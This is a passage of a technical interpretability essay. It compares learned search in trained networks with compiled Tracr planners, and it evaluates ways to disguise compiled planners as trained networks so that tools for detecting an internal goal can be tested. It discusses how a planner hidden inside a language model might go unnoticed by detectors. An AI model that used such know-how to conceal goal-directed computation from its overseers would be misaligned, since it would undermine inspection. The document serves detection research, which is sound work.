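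Backup parts make that kind of search less reliable. In the Sudoku network, ten cells each have two neurons that respond when one digit remains. When Kniazev and Fijalkow switched off all the neurons for a cell together, the probability of the correct move fell by 0.59. They don't report what happens if only one neuron of a pair is off, but the other might make up for part of the loss. A tool that removes parts one at a time could then underestimate the effect of both. In the planner, such underestimates arise mainly where two routes are equally short.

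A compiled planner contains only the algorithm it was compiled from, while a trained one may also use heuristics it learned earlier in training. Saparov and colleagues explained nearly all the answers of their best networks with one search algorithm, but they acknowledge that the networks might use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs. Their analysis keeps only attention steps that merge sets of states or copy from a state reachable from the start or the goal, so it could miss a heuristic used alongside the search.

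### Search that networks learned

The route-finding networks of Saparov and colleagues are probably the closest trained counterparts to the planner. They share some of its traits because the researchers wanted networks they could analyse. For example, each network received tokens and positions as one-hot values in separate dimensions.

What these networks learned depended heavily on their training maps. Saparov and colleagues measure a map's difficulty by its lookahead, roughly how many moves ahead a network must look to tell which first move is right. When they drew the connections at random, most maps had a lookahead of only 1 or 2. A network trained on these did badly at a lookahead of 5, even though its training had included some such maps. Training on star-shaped maps gave better results, but the network still did worse on random maps. Finally, they trained a network on maps with evenly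 spread lookaheads and without the patterns that make shortcuts work, and it was almost perfect on all three kinds of map.

The trained search is also less efficient than one a programmer would write. The networks often did not make the merge that would have extended their sets of reachable states fastest. They did not need to, because they had more layers than the largest lookahead required.

For each map size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 copies of an eight-layer network from different random starting weights. Fewer copies learned the task as the maps grew, and almost none did on the largest. On 31-state maps, bigger networks improved faster at first but didn't consistently solve the task sooner. Networks trained to write out a depth-first search, which follows one route until it fails and then backs up, needed only three layers but also struggled on larger maps.

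Tracr doesn't have this difficulty, since a planner for 64 states is a larger version of the planner for six. A detector that works on large compiled planners may therefore have been tested on networks that training would rarely produce.

None of the three best-studied examples includes a separate goal variable that someone has found and swapped.

| Trained network | What researchers found inside | Where the goal comes from | Separate goal variable |
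|---|---|---|---|
| Route finder | Sets of reachable states that grow from layer to layer | A token in the input | None identified |
| Sudoku solver | Which digits each row, column and box contains | The rules of the puzzle, which never change | None identified; the study didn't look for one |
| Sokoban player | Competing plans for each direction | Rewards during training | None identified |

The route finder may use the goal later than the planner does. The planner uses its goal in layer 2, and every distance depends on that goal. If each position in the route finder collects the states reachable from it, much of that work is the same for any goal, and the goal only determines which first move to choose. A detector designed around the planner could then look for the goal too early. The analysis also does not rule out that the route finder works backwards from the goal, which would be more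 like the planner.

The Sudoku solver was trained on examples of search, with markers that show where a solver guesses and where it gives up on a guess. Kniazev and Fijalkow analysed the forced moves, where only one digit fits, so how the network chooses a guess remains unknown. The network's equivalent of a goal, a grid that obeys the rules, seems to be spread over many heads that each check part of the board. Changing one rule, for instance to allow repeated digits within a box, would probably mean editing several heads.

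*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* describes a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries information from one step to the next, and is not a transformer. It has 1.28 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 Small. Training rewarded it for putting boxes on targets and penalized it slightly for every step.

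Even so, the agent often walks in circles at the start of a level before it pushes a box. The researchers conclude that it learned to pace because this gives the network more time to compute. When they let it process the starting position several times before its first move, it solved more levels.

Inside the network, groups of channels represent plans, with separate channels for each direction of movement. It extends a plan in a straight line and adds turns near walls. If a plan runs into a wall, negative values travel back along it and weaken it. When the researchers removed these values, the agent ignored the wall. Plans for different directions suppress each other until one wins, which the talk describes as a sort of value function.

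The compiled planner stores each option's distance and picks the option with the smaller distance. The Sokoban network also compares options and chooses one, but it does so through competition between plans, which a detector that looks for a table of candidate values might miss. This competition also has no obvious place to insert a new goal.

These are only three networks, and other work suggests that learned search occurs more widely. Saparov and colleagues cite evidence that language models perform shallow searches in a single pass. They also cite a study that found an internal map in transformers trained to solve mazes. An internal map is only part of a planner, though, and a network could use one to follow a memorised route.

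### Which trained networks reduce to short programs

We can learn more about trained models from success on a compiled one if training sometimes produces networks close to RASP programs. The most direct evidence that it does comes from Huang and colleagues, who decompile transformers. They first rewrite the whole transformer as a program in D-RASP, their softmax version of RASP. The program gives exactly the same outputs as the network if layer norm behaves as a fixed scale. Every path through the layers becomes a separate variable, so the program can be very long. For the four-layer network that finds the most frequent character, it had 16,201,616 lines.

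After pruning the program, they try to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations, such as "select the previous position". They count the result as a success if the short program's output matches the network's at every position on at least 90% of inputs.

Success depended mostly on whether the network could handle inputs longer than those it trained on. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150.

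| Type of task | Networks that handled longer inputs | Of these, reduced to a short program | Networks that did not | Of these, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms (best network per task) | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages (best network per language) | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The successes included sorting, counting, and copying a list with no repeated items. The three failures among the algorithms were adding binary numbers, copying a list with many repeated items, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even.

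The five formal languages where the method failed despite good performance on long inputs are the ones where layer norm mattered. One of them consists of strings of balanced brackets nested at most three deep. The method worked for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, so the failure at 3 probably has more to do with that particular network than with the difficulty of the language.

Across training runs with different random starting weights, the link between handling longer inputs and reducing to a short program is strong but not exact. Of ten networks trained to copy lists with no repeated pair of neighbouring items, all handled long inputs, but only seven reduced to short programs. On a task that interleaves three sequences, none of the ten passed the long-input test, but two still reduced to short programs.

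The ten networks that learned to find the most frequent character gave seven different circuits after pruning, but only one program. The same algorithm can therefore use different heads in different trained networks, while Tracr puts it in the same place every time it compiles the same program. A detector that learned where Tracr puts a search, without recognising what the search does, would probably be useless on trained networks.

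A network can also be almost perfectly accurate on the input lengths used in training without containing a short program. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on those lengths but failed on longer inputs, and applied the method to match them only on the training lengths. Three reduced to short programs. The other three didn't, and seem to rely on tangled mechanisms even at those lengths.

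Their tasks did not include route finding or planning. The route finder that could handle searches only slightly longer than those in its training would be interesting to try next. Its limited success resembles that of the networks that failed to reduce, but the comparison is weak because a difficult map is not the same as a long input.

Another approach is to train networks that are close to programs from the start. According to Huang and colleagues, three groups, beginning with Friedman and colleagues in 2023, have trained transformer variants built for this purpose, with discrete values and discrete attention. Some of these variants also give each head's output its own space in the residual stream. The variants share several traits with Tracr's models, although their weights come from training. Training such a network to plan could show whether a detector that works on compiled planners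 also works on a learned search, though nobody would know in advance what the detector should find.

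## Can a compiled optimizer be made to look trained without losing the known answer?

Several methods can make a compiled network look more like a trained one. Some rewrite Tracr's weights, while others train a new network to follow the same program or add compiled layers to a language model. Most of them leave us somewhat less certain about what the finished network does, and in a planner, the goal is the part we are most likely to become unsure of.

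### Rotating the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues suggest rotation as a simple way to disguise a Tracr model. It uses an orthogonal matrix R, which turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. The rotated network stores xR wherever the original stored x, and its weights change to compensate:

W_QK → Rᵀ W_QK R, W_OV → Rᵀ W_OV R, W₁ → Rᵀ W₁, W₂ → W₂ R.

Since R Rᵀ is the identity matrix, the rotations cancel, and the attention score (xR)(Rᵀ W_QK R)(xR)ᵀ equals the original x W_QK xᵀ. The rotations also cancel at the input of every MLP layer.

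Rotating the compiled weights by R preserves the known answer exactly, and anyone who has R can undo the rotation to check. In the planner that reads its map from the input, changing the goal from 5 to 2 still swaps two rows of W₂ in the layer that sets the starting distances. After the rotation, this swap changes 296 numbers instead of four, because each row generally has 148 nonzero numbers.

However, rotation leaves the attention patterns and the activity of every hidden unit unchanged, so a plot of the planner's heads still shows the map.

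### Compressing the residual stream

Compression goes further by forcing the network's variables to share space. Lindner and colleagues add a matrix W that compresses a compiled model's residual stream from D dimensions to a smaller number d. The network applies W whenever a layer writes to the stream and Wᵀ whenever a layer reads from it. All layers use the same W, and training changes only W.

The training minimises the sum of two losses. One measures how far the compressed model's outputs are from the compiled model's. The other compares what each layer computes:

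L_layer = Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x))²,

where hᵢ(x) is the output of layer i in the compiled model and ĥᵢ(x) is the output of the same layer in the compressed one. The second loss is there to preserve the known answer, since a model could produce the right outputs in a different way. A run takes 300,000 training steps, which is one to four hours on two processor cores.

For `frac_prevs`, the residual stream could be compressed from 14 dimensions to 6 without any loss of performance, but compressing it further made the results worse. Lindner and colleagues examined W in an 8-dimensional version. The variables the program needs (`tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly had their own dimensions, while the dimensions for the letters a, b and c disappeared because the program never uses them.

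The position labels ended up in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. It works here because only one position label is active at a time. For example, five labels could point in directions spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane. The active label would score 1 along its own direction and at most 0.31 along the others, so a later layer could still tell which one it was.

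The directions for `is_x` and `tokens:x` also overlapped, which makes sense because the two variables carry nearly the same information. A tool that found one would also partly find the other.

The compressed sorting model was less faithful. Its answers were almost perfect, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's stayed around 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to `target_pos`, the variable for each token's place in the sorted list, which the compressed model seemed to store as a single number. The second loss was supposed to prevent this kind of change but did not, so the compiler's labels no longer described the network exactly.

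The planner's distances are also ordered whole numbers, so compression might re-encode them in the same way. A tool that correctly reported one direction for a distance would then score lower if the label listed a separate dimension for each value. An average over whole layers could also hide a problem with the goal, which takes up only 2 of the planner's 148 dimensions. The tester should therefore compare the two networks one variable at a time.

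Lindner and colleagues considered looser versions, such as using a different matrix for each layer or training some of the other weights too. These would probably give more realistic networks, but training could also depart from the program in more ways. They would still leave much of Tracr's structure in place. *InterpBench* criticizes linear compression for keeping components that are entirely zero, so a compressed planner would still have six idle layers.

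### Training a new network to follow the program

*InterpBench* trains a new, more ordinary transformer to work the same way inside as the compiled network, without reusing Tracr's weights. The new network has up to four attention heads per layer, while Tracr's networks usually have one or two. Each head or MLP layer in the compiled network has a counterpart in the same layer of the new one, with the heads paired at random. The new network's remaining components have no counterpart.

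The training method, strict interchange intervention training, relies on activation swaps. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick two inputs and one component of the template. Run both networks on the first input, but replace the output of that component, and of its counterpart, with the output it gives on the second input. Penalise the new network if its answer differs from the template's.
2. Pick a spare component in the new network and replace its output in the same way. Penalise the network if its answer to the first input is no longer correct.
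3. Run the new network normally and penalise wrong answers.

Suppose the planner were the template and step 1 picked the layer that computes the starting distances. If the first input had goal 5 and the second had goal 2, the template would plan for goal 2 on the first map after the swap. The new network would have to do the same, so copying the planner's usual answers would not be enough.

The second step makes the method strict. Earlier interchange intervention training left it out, and spare components ended up doing part of the computation. *InterpBench* included it and trained its 16 main networks until they passed both kinds of swap test on all the validation data. For 69 later networks, it changed the second step to give each spare component a 50% chance of being swapped, and swapped all the selected components at once, to stop spare components from acting as backups for each other.

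*InterpBench* measured realism in two ways. It first compared the distribution of the weights with that of an ordinary trained network for `frac_prevs`, where a score of 0 means the distributions are identical. It then ran the circuit finder ACDC at many thresholds, replaced the components ACDC rejected with their average values, and recorded the network's remaining accuracy. The table shows how closely these accuracies followed those of ordinary trained networks, averaged over five tasks.

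| Network | Difference in weights from a trained network | Correlation with trained networks under pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Strict training | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Training without the strict step | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Both kinds of training produce networks much closer to ordinary ones than Tracr does. The version without the strict step comes slightly closer, as one would expect if more realism meant less certainty, but *InterpBench* considers the difference too small to support a strong claim.

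The known answer is also weaker than the perfect swap tests suggest. In the main networks, swapping a single spare component between inputs changed at most 9% of answers, and usually none. Setting a component to zero is a harsher test, and doing this to a typical spare component changed 75% of the answers in the network that subtracts the fraction of closing parentheses from the fraction of opening ones. When *InterpBench* replaced all the spare components of the `frac_prevs` network with their averages at once, none of the answers stayed within 0.05 of the correct value. The networks that output categories were less affected, with accuracies between 63% and 100%.

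*InterpBench* notes that zeroing is widely considered unreliable, and that removing many components at once can push any network into states it never normally reaches. But part of the effect comes from the training method. The strict step tests only whether input-dependent changes in a spare component's output matter, so the component can still add a constant.

This is a serious gap for a planner whose goal is stored in the weights, because activation swaps cannot detect such a goal. Part of the goal could end up in a spare component without any penalty. The goal therefore has to vary during training, for instance by appearing as an extra input token.

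### How circuit finders did on the trained networks

*InterpBench* ran five circuit finders on its 16 main networks: ACDC, Subnetwork Probing on whole components, Subnetwork Probing on single connections, and two versions of Edge Attribution Patching, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection at once. The second version averages the gradients over several steps between two activations, which helps when a single gradient is misleading.

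The table compares ACDC with each of the other methods. The middle column gives the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from that method, counting ties as half.

| Compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork Probing on components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork Probing on connections | 54% | 0.03 |
| Edge Attribution Patching | 91% | 0.00006 |
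| Edge Attribution Patching with averaged gradients | 56% | 0.10 |

In Conmy and colleagues' tests, ACDC and Subnetwork Probing did about equally well at recovering circuits that people had found by hand in language models. *InterpBench* used more networks, whose correct circuits were known with more certainty, and could detect a difference in performance between the two methods. This is a good argument for building many test networks.

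ACDC also found the components more easily in the Tracr versions, scoring at least as high on them as on the strictly trained networks for almost every task. A tool will therefore probably score higher on plain Tracr weights than on more realistic ones.

The new networks have unusually small gradients, possibly because training continued until they were perfect. This may be why the plain gradient method did so badly, and a tester could mistake its poor results for evidence of a general fault in gradient methods.

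The labels also identify only whole heads and MLP layers. In a planner, they would identify the layer that sets the starting distances, but not the directions within its output that encode the goal. *InterpBench* suggests extending the training to parts of the residual stream in future work. It did not use its networks to test sparse autoencoders because each network does only one small task.

### Training on a program's intermediate values

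The looping compiler *ALTA* comes with a method called trace supervision, which guides a network's training more closely. It runs a program on a set of training inputs and records every variable's value before and after each layer. The MLP weights are then trained to turn the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs. In the published experiments, the compiler still sets all the other weights, including those of the attention heads.

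Shaw and colleagues tested this on the parity task, training on rows of up to 20 symbols and testing on rows of 21 to 40. They compared three programs that all give perfect answers when compiled.

| Program | How it works | After trace supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, absolute positions | Passes the result from each numbered position to the next | Fails on rows longer than those in training |
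| Sequential, relative positions | Passes the result along to whichever position is next on the right | Works on all the lengths tested |
| Sum and modulo | Counts all the 1s in one step, then looks up whether the count is odd | Fails if a row has more 1s than any in training |

The first program failed because training never set the embeddings for positions 21 to 40, and the third failed because its table had no entries for the larger counts. Supervising every step therefore taught the intended algorithm only when the training inputs used every part of the program.

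*ALTA* gives a way to predict this without training anything. A program is minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition from a rule, would change its result on some training input. Shaw and colleagues prove that the compiled MLP weights of a minimal program are a local optimum: changing any single weight increases the loss, which includes a small penalty on weight size. If the program is not minimal, some weights can change without affecting any training answer, so training need not preserve them. The minimal versions of the three parity programs succeeded and failed in the same places as the trained networks.

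This applies to the six-state planner in its loop form. Fifteen rules update its distances and actions, and six of them matter only when a state's nearer neighbour is three or four moves from the goal. If no training map had a route longer than three moves, the other nine rules would be enough, and the trained network could fail on longer routes even though the tester's label described a complete search. Before training, the tester should check that the maps use all fifteen rules.

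The goal would be preserved because, in the loop planner, it appears only in the starting value of `dist`, which comes from the position embeddings, and those stay compiled. But this also means only the MLP layers would look trained.

Shaw and colleagues trained several transformer variants on parity with only final answers as feedback, and none found the sequential algorithm. All of them behaved like the sum-and-modulo program. The minimal sequential program has only 7 rules, compared with 31 for the sum-and-modulo program, but it needs many more layers. The results were similar on SCAN, a test of turning commands such as "jump twice" into lists of actions. Their program for SCAN can need up to 512 layers, and ordinary networks with as many as 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers still generalised poorly. A planner that sweeps repeatedly is a similar kind of algorithm, so a tester can't assume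 that training on the right answers alone would produce one.

### Training networks that convert into programs

Another option is to train a transformer under restrictions that let someone convert it into readable code afterwards. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced this kind of transformer, which builds on Tracr.

The tester would have to read the finished program and decide whether it searches. That might be difficult for a larger network, given how long Huang and colleagues' programs were before pruning. Training may also produce a network that doesn't search at all, which would be more useful as a control.

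Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, trained a small story generator under a different restriction so that they could compile it into a larger network. Its arithmetic had to be exact in a 16-bit number format that skips some whole numbers outside the range −256 to 256. Each hidden unit therefore adds up whole-number weights and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The range of possible totals is at most 511 wide, which is narrow enough for a pair of ReLU units to compute this output exactly.

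The generator learned from 50 million characters of children's stories in 73 minutes. Chawla and Dhiman then converted it into a fixed whole-number version with 5.7 million nonzero weights. Both versions rank the correct next character first 76% of the time, so the conversion caused little or no loss of accuracy. The generator needs 1.145 bits to encode each character of new stories, while Chawla and Dhiman's unrestricted comparison model, with 260,000 weights, needs 0.894. The restrictions may explain some of this gap, but the two models also differ in other ways.

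Someone can also reproduce a model's arithmetic exactly without knowing its algorithm. Chawla and Dhiman can reproduce every calculation the story generator makes, but nobody has explained how its 5.7 million weights predict the next character. A planner trained this way would have the same problem.

### Training the compiled weights further

The most direct way to make compiled weights look trained is to continue training them. Silva, Thorén and Monperrus (2025), in *Gradient-Based Program Repair*, did this to fix bugs. They randomly changed six RASP programs, including sorting and reversing a list, in up to five places to create 1,466 faulty versions. One faulty version should count how often each token occurs, but it compares tokens with "greater than or equal to" instead of "equal to". For the input a, c, d, b, a, d, it outputs 6, 3, 2, 4, 6, 2 instead of 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2.

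In one experiment, each faulty program was compiled with Tracr and the resulting network was trained on 40,000 examples of correct behaviour. Before training, half of the networks got 2% or fewer of the test inputs right. Afterwards, most networks were nearly perfect for five of the six programs. Networks for the sixth, which ranks tokens by frequency, improved, but most stayed imperfect. Training brought 45.4% of programs with four faults to at least 99% accuracy, and 33.6% of those with five.

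Silva and colleagues judged the repaired networks only by their outputs, so a network may have corrected the faulty selector or learned some other way to produce the right counts. They describe turning the repaired weights back into readable code as an open problem. Fine-tuning a correct planner would create the same uncertainty, because its internal search could change while its answers stayed correct.

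A tester could measure this with a planner by compiling it with goal 5, then training it on examples that are correct for goal 2. The simple fix is to swap two rows in the layer that sets the starting distances, and the tester could check whether training does that or spreads the change over many layers. The maps would have to vary, because on a single map the last layer could learn the six new actions and leave the old goal in place.

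Training would probably change some weights more than others, because Tracr's attention heads get almost no gradient for where they read. The lookup tables could change a lot while the heads that read the map stayed as Tracr made them. This would help preserve the known answer but leave a strong sign that a compiler had built the network.

### Adding a program to a language model

A compiled program can also go inside a real language model, where trained weights surround it. Qwenputer and QwenPU build a processor into the language model Qwen3.5-4B by adding layers that run ordinary C programs. A route planner written in C could presumably run there too, but slowly. According to Chawla and Dhiman, QwenPU needs about 25,000 tokens of the host model to produce one character of a story.

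Their own system compiles the story generator directly, so it needs one token per character. It puts 40 compiled layers in front of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. On ordinary text, every compiled component outputs exactly zero. Across 16 prompts, the merged model's predictions were very close to the original's, and 15 continuations were identical.

Story characters have their own tokens, which the compiled layers process while a flag turns off the original layers. The host classifies each message as a story request or not, and the generator is used only for story requests. This classification was correct for 56 of 60 messages. The four mistakes included a request for a haiku and a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

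The known answer is almost as certain as in a standalone compiled model. Chawla and Dhiman compared the merged network with the whole-number version over runs of 300 characters, both alone and after ordinary text, and found no differences. They acknowledge that these checks don't cover every sequence.

However, anyone who inspected the merged model would quickly notice the addition. The residual stream grew from 1,024 to 5,632 dimensions, and the host's matrices are zero in all the new dimensions. The vocabulary gained 8,192 tokens, each combining one of 64 characters with one of 128 position numbers. The 18.1 GB file is large for a model with 0.8 billion weights, and the model can be compared with the public Qwen3.5-0.8B. Layers that output exactly zero on all ordinary text would also stand out.

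A detector could use any of these signs to flag a hidden planner without detecting planning itself. The tester would therefore need to add a non-planning program, such as the simulator from the detector test, to another copy of the host in the same way, so that both models have the same extra layers, dimensions and tokens. Even then, finding the planner's goal would mostly mean examining the added part, since the trained weights around it play no role in the planning.

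### Which method suits the planner

These methods give certainty about the known answer by restricting what training can change. Rotation involves no training, so it keeps every label but leaves most of Tracr's traits in place. Fine-tuning has almost no restrictions, so it could change any label or trait. For the planner, this mainly affects where the goal ends up.

| Method | Where the planner's goal would probably be | How a tester could confirm it |
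|---|---|---|
| Rotation | In two known directions | Undo the rotation |
| Compression | In directions that may overlap with other variables | Compare each variable with the original |
| Strict training | In the output of one known MLP layer, if the goal varied in training | Swap goals and check the plans |
| Trace supervision | In the compiled starting distances | Read the position embeddings |
| Training a convertible network | Unknown until after the conversion | Read the resulting program |
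| Further training | Anywhere | No established method |
| Adding it to a language model | In known dimensions of the added layers | Compare with the standalone planner |

Strict training seems best for the main test because it changes the attention heads, MLP layers and residual stream together, while still tying each step of the search to a known component. Rotation takes little compute and can serve as a first check. If a tool finds the goal in the plain planner but not in the rotated one, it was relying on Tracr's labelled dimensions.

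Nobody seems to have trained a planner this way, and it may be difficult. The largest *InterpBench* network with a published description has six layers, while the six-state planner that reads its map from the input has 24. However, Sun and Toneva used the same method successfully on programs with several steps. Saparov and colleagues' route finders often failed to learn larger maps, but they received feedback only on their final answers, whereas the swaps would also provide it on the intermediate distances.

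A planner for four states would be a more manageable start. It needs at most three sweeps, which is 16 layers under Tracr's rules. There are only 65,536 maps, and adding the goal as an extra token makes 262,144 combinations, so the tester can run every one and compare the actions with the compiled planner's.

After training, the tester could build the goal into the network by replacing the goal token with a fixed vector that no input can change. Substituting the vector for another state would then change the goal. The list of 262,144 results already includes the network's plans under each goal, so if the plan after a swap differed from the listed plan for the new goal on any map, the conversion would contain a mistake.
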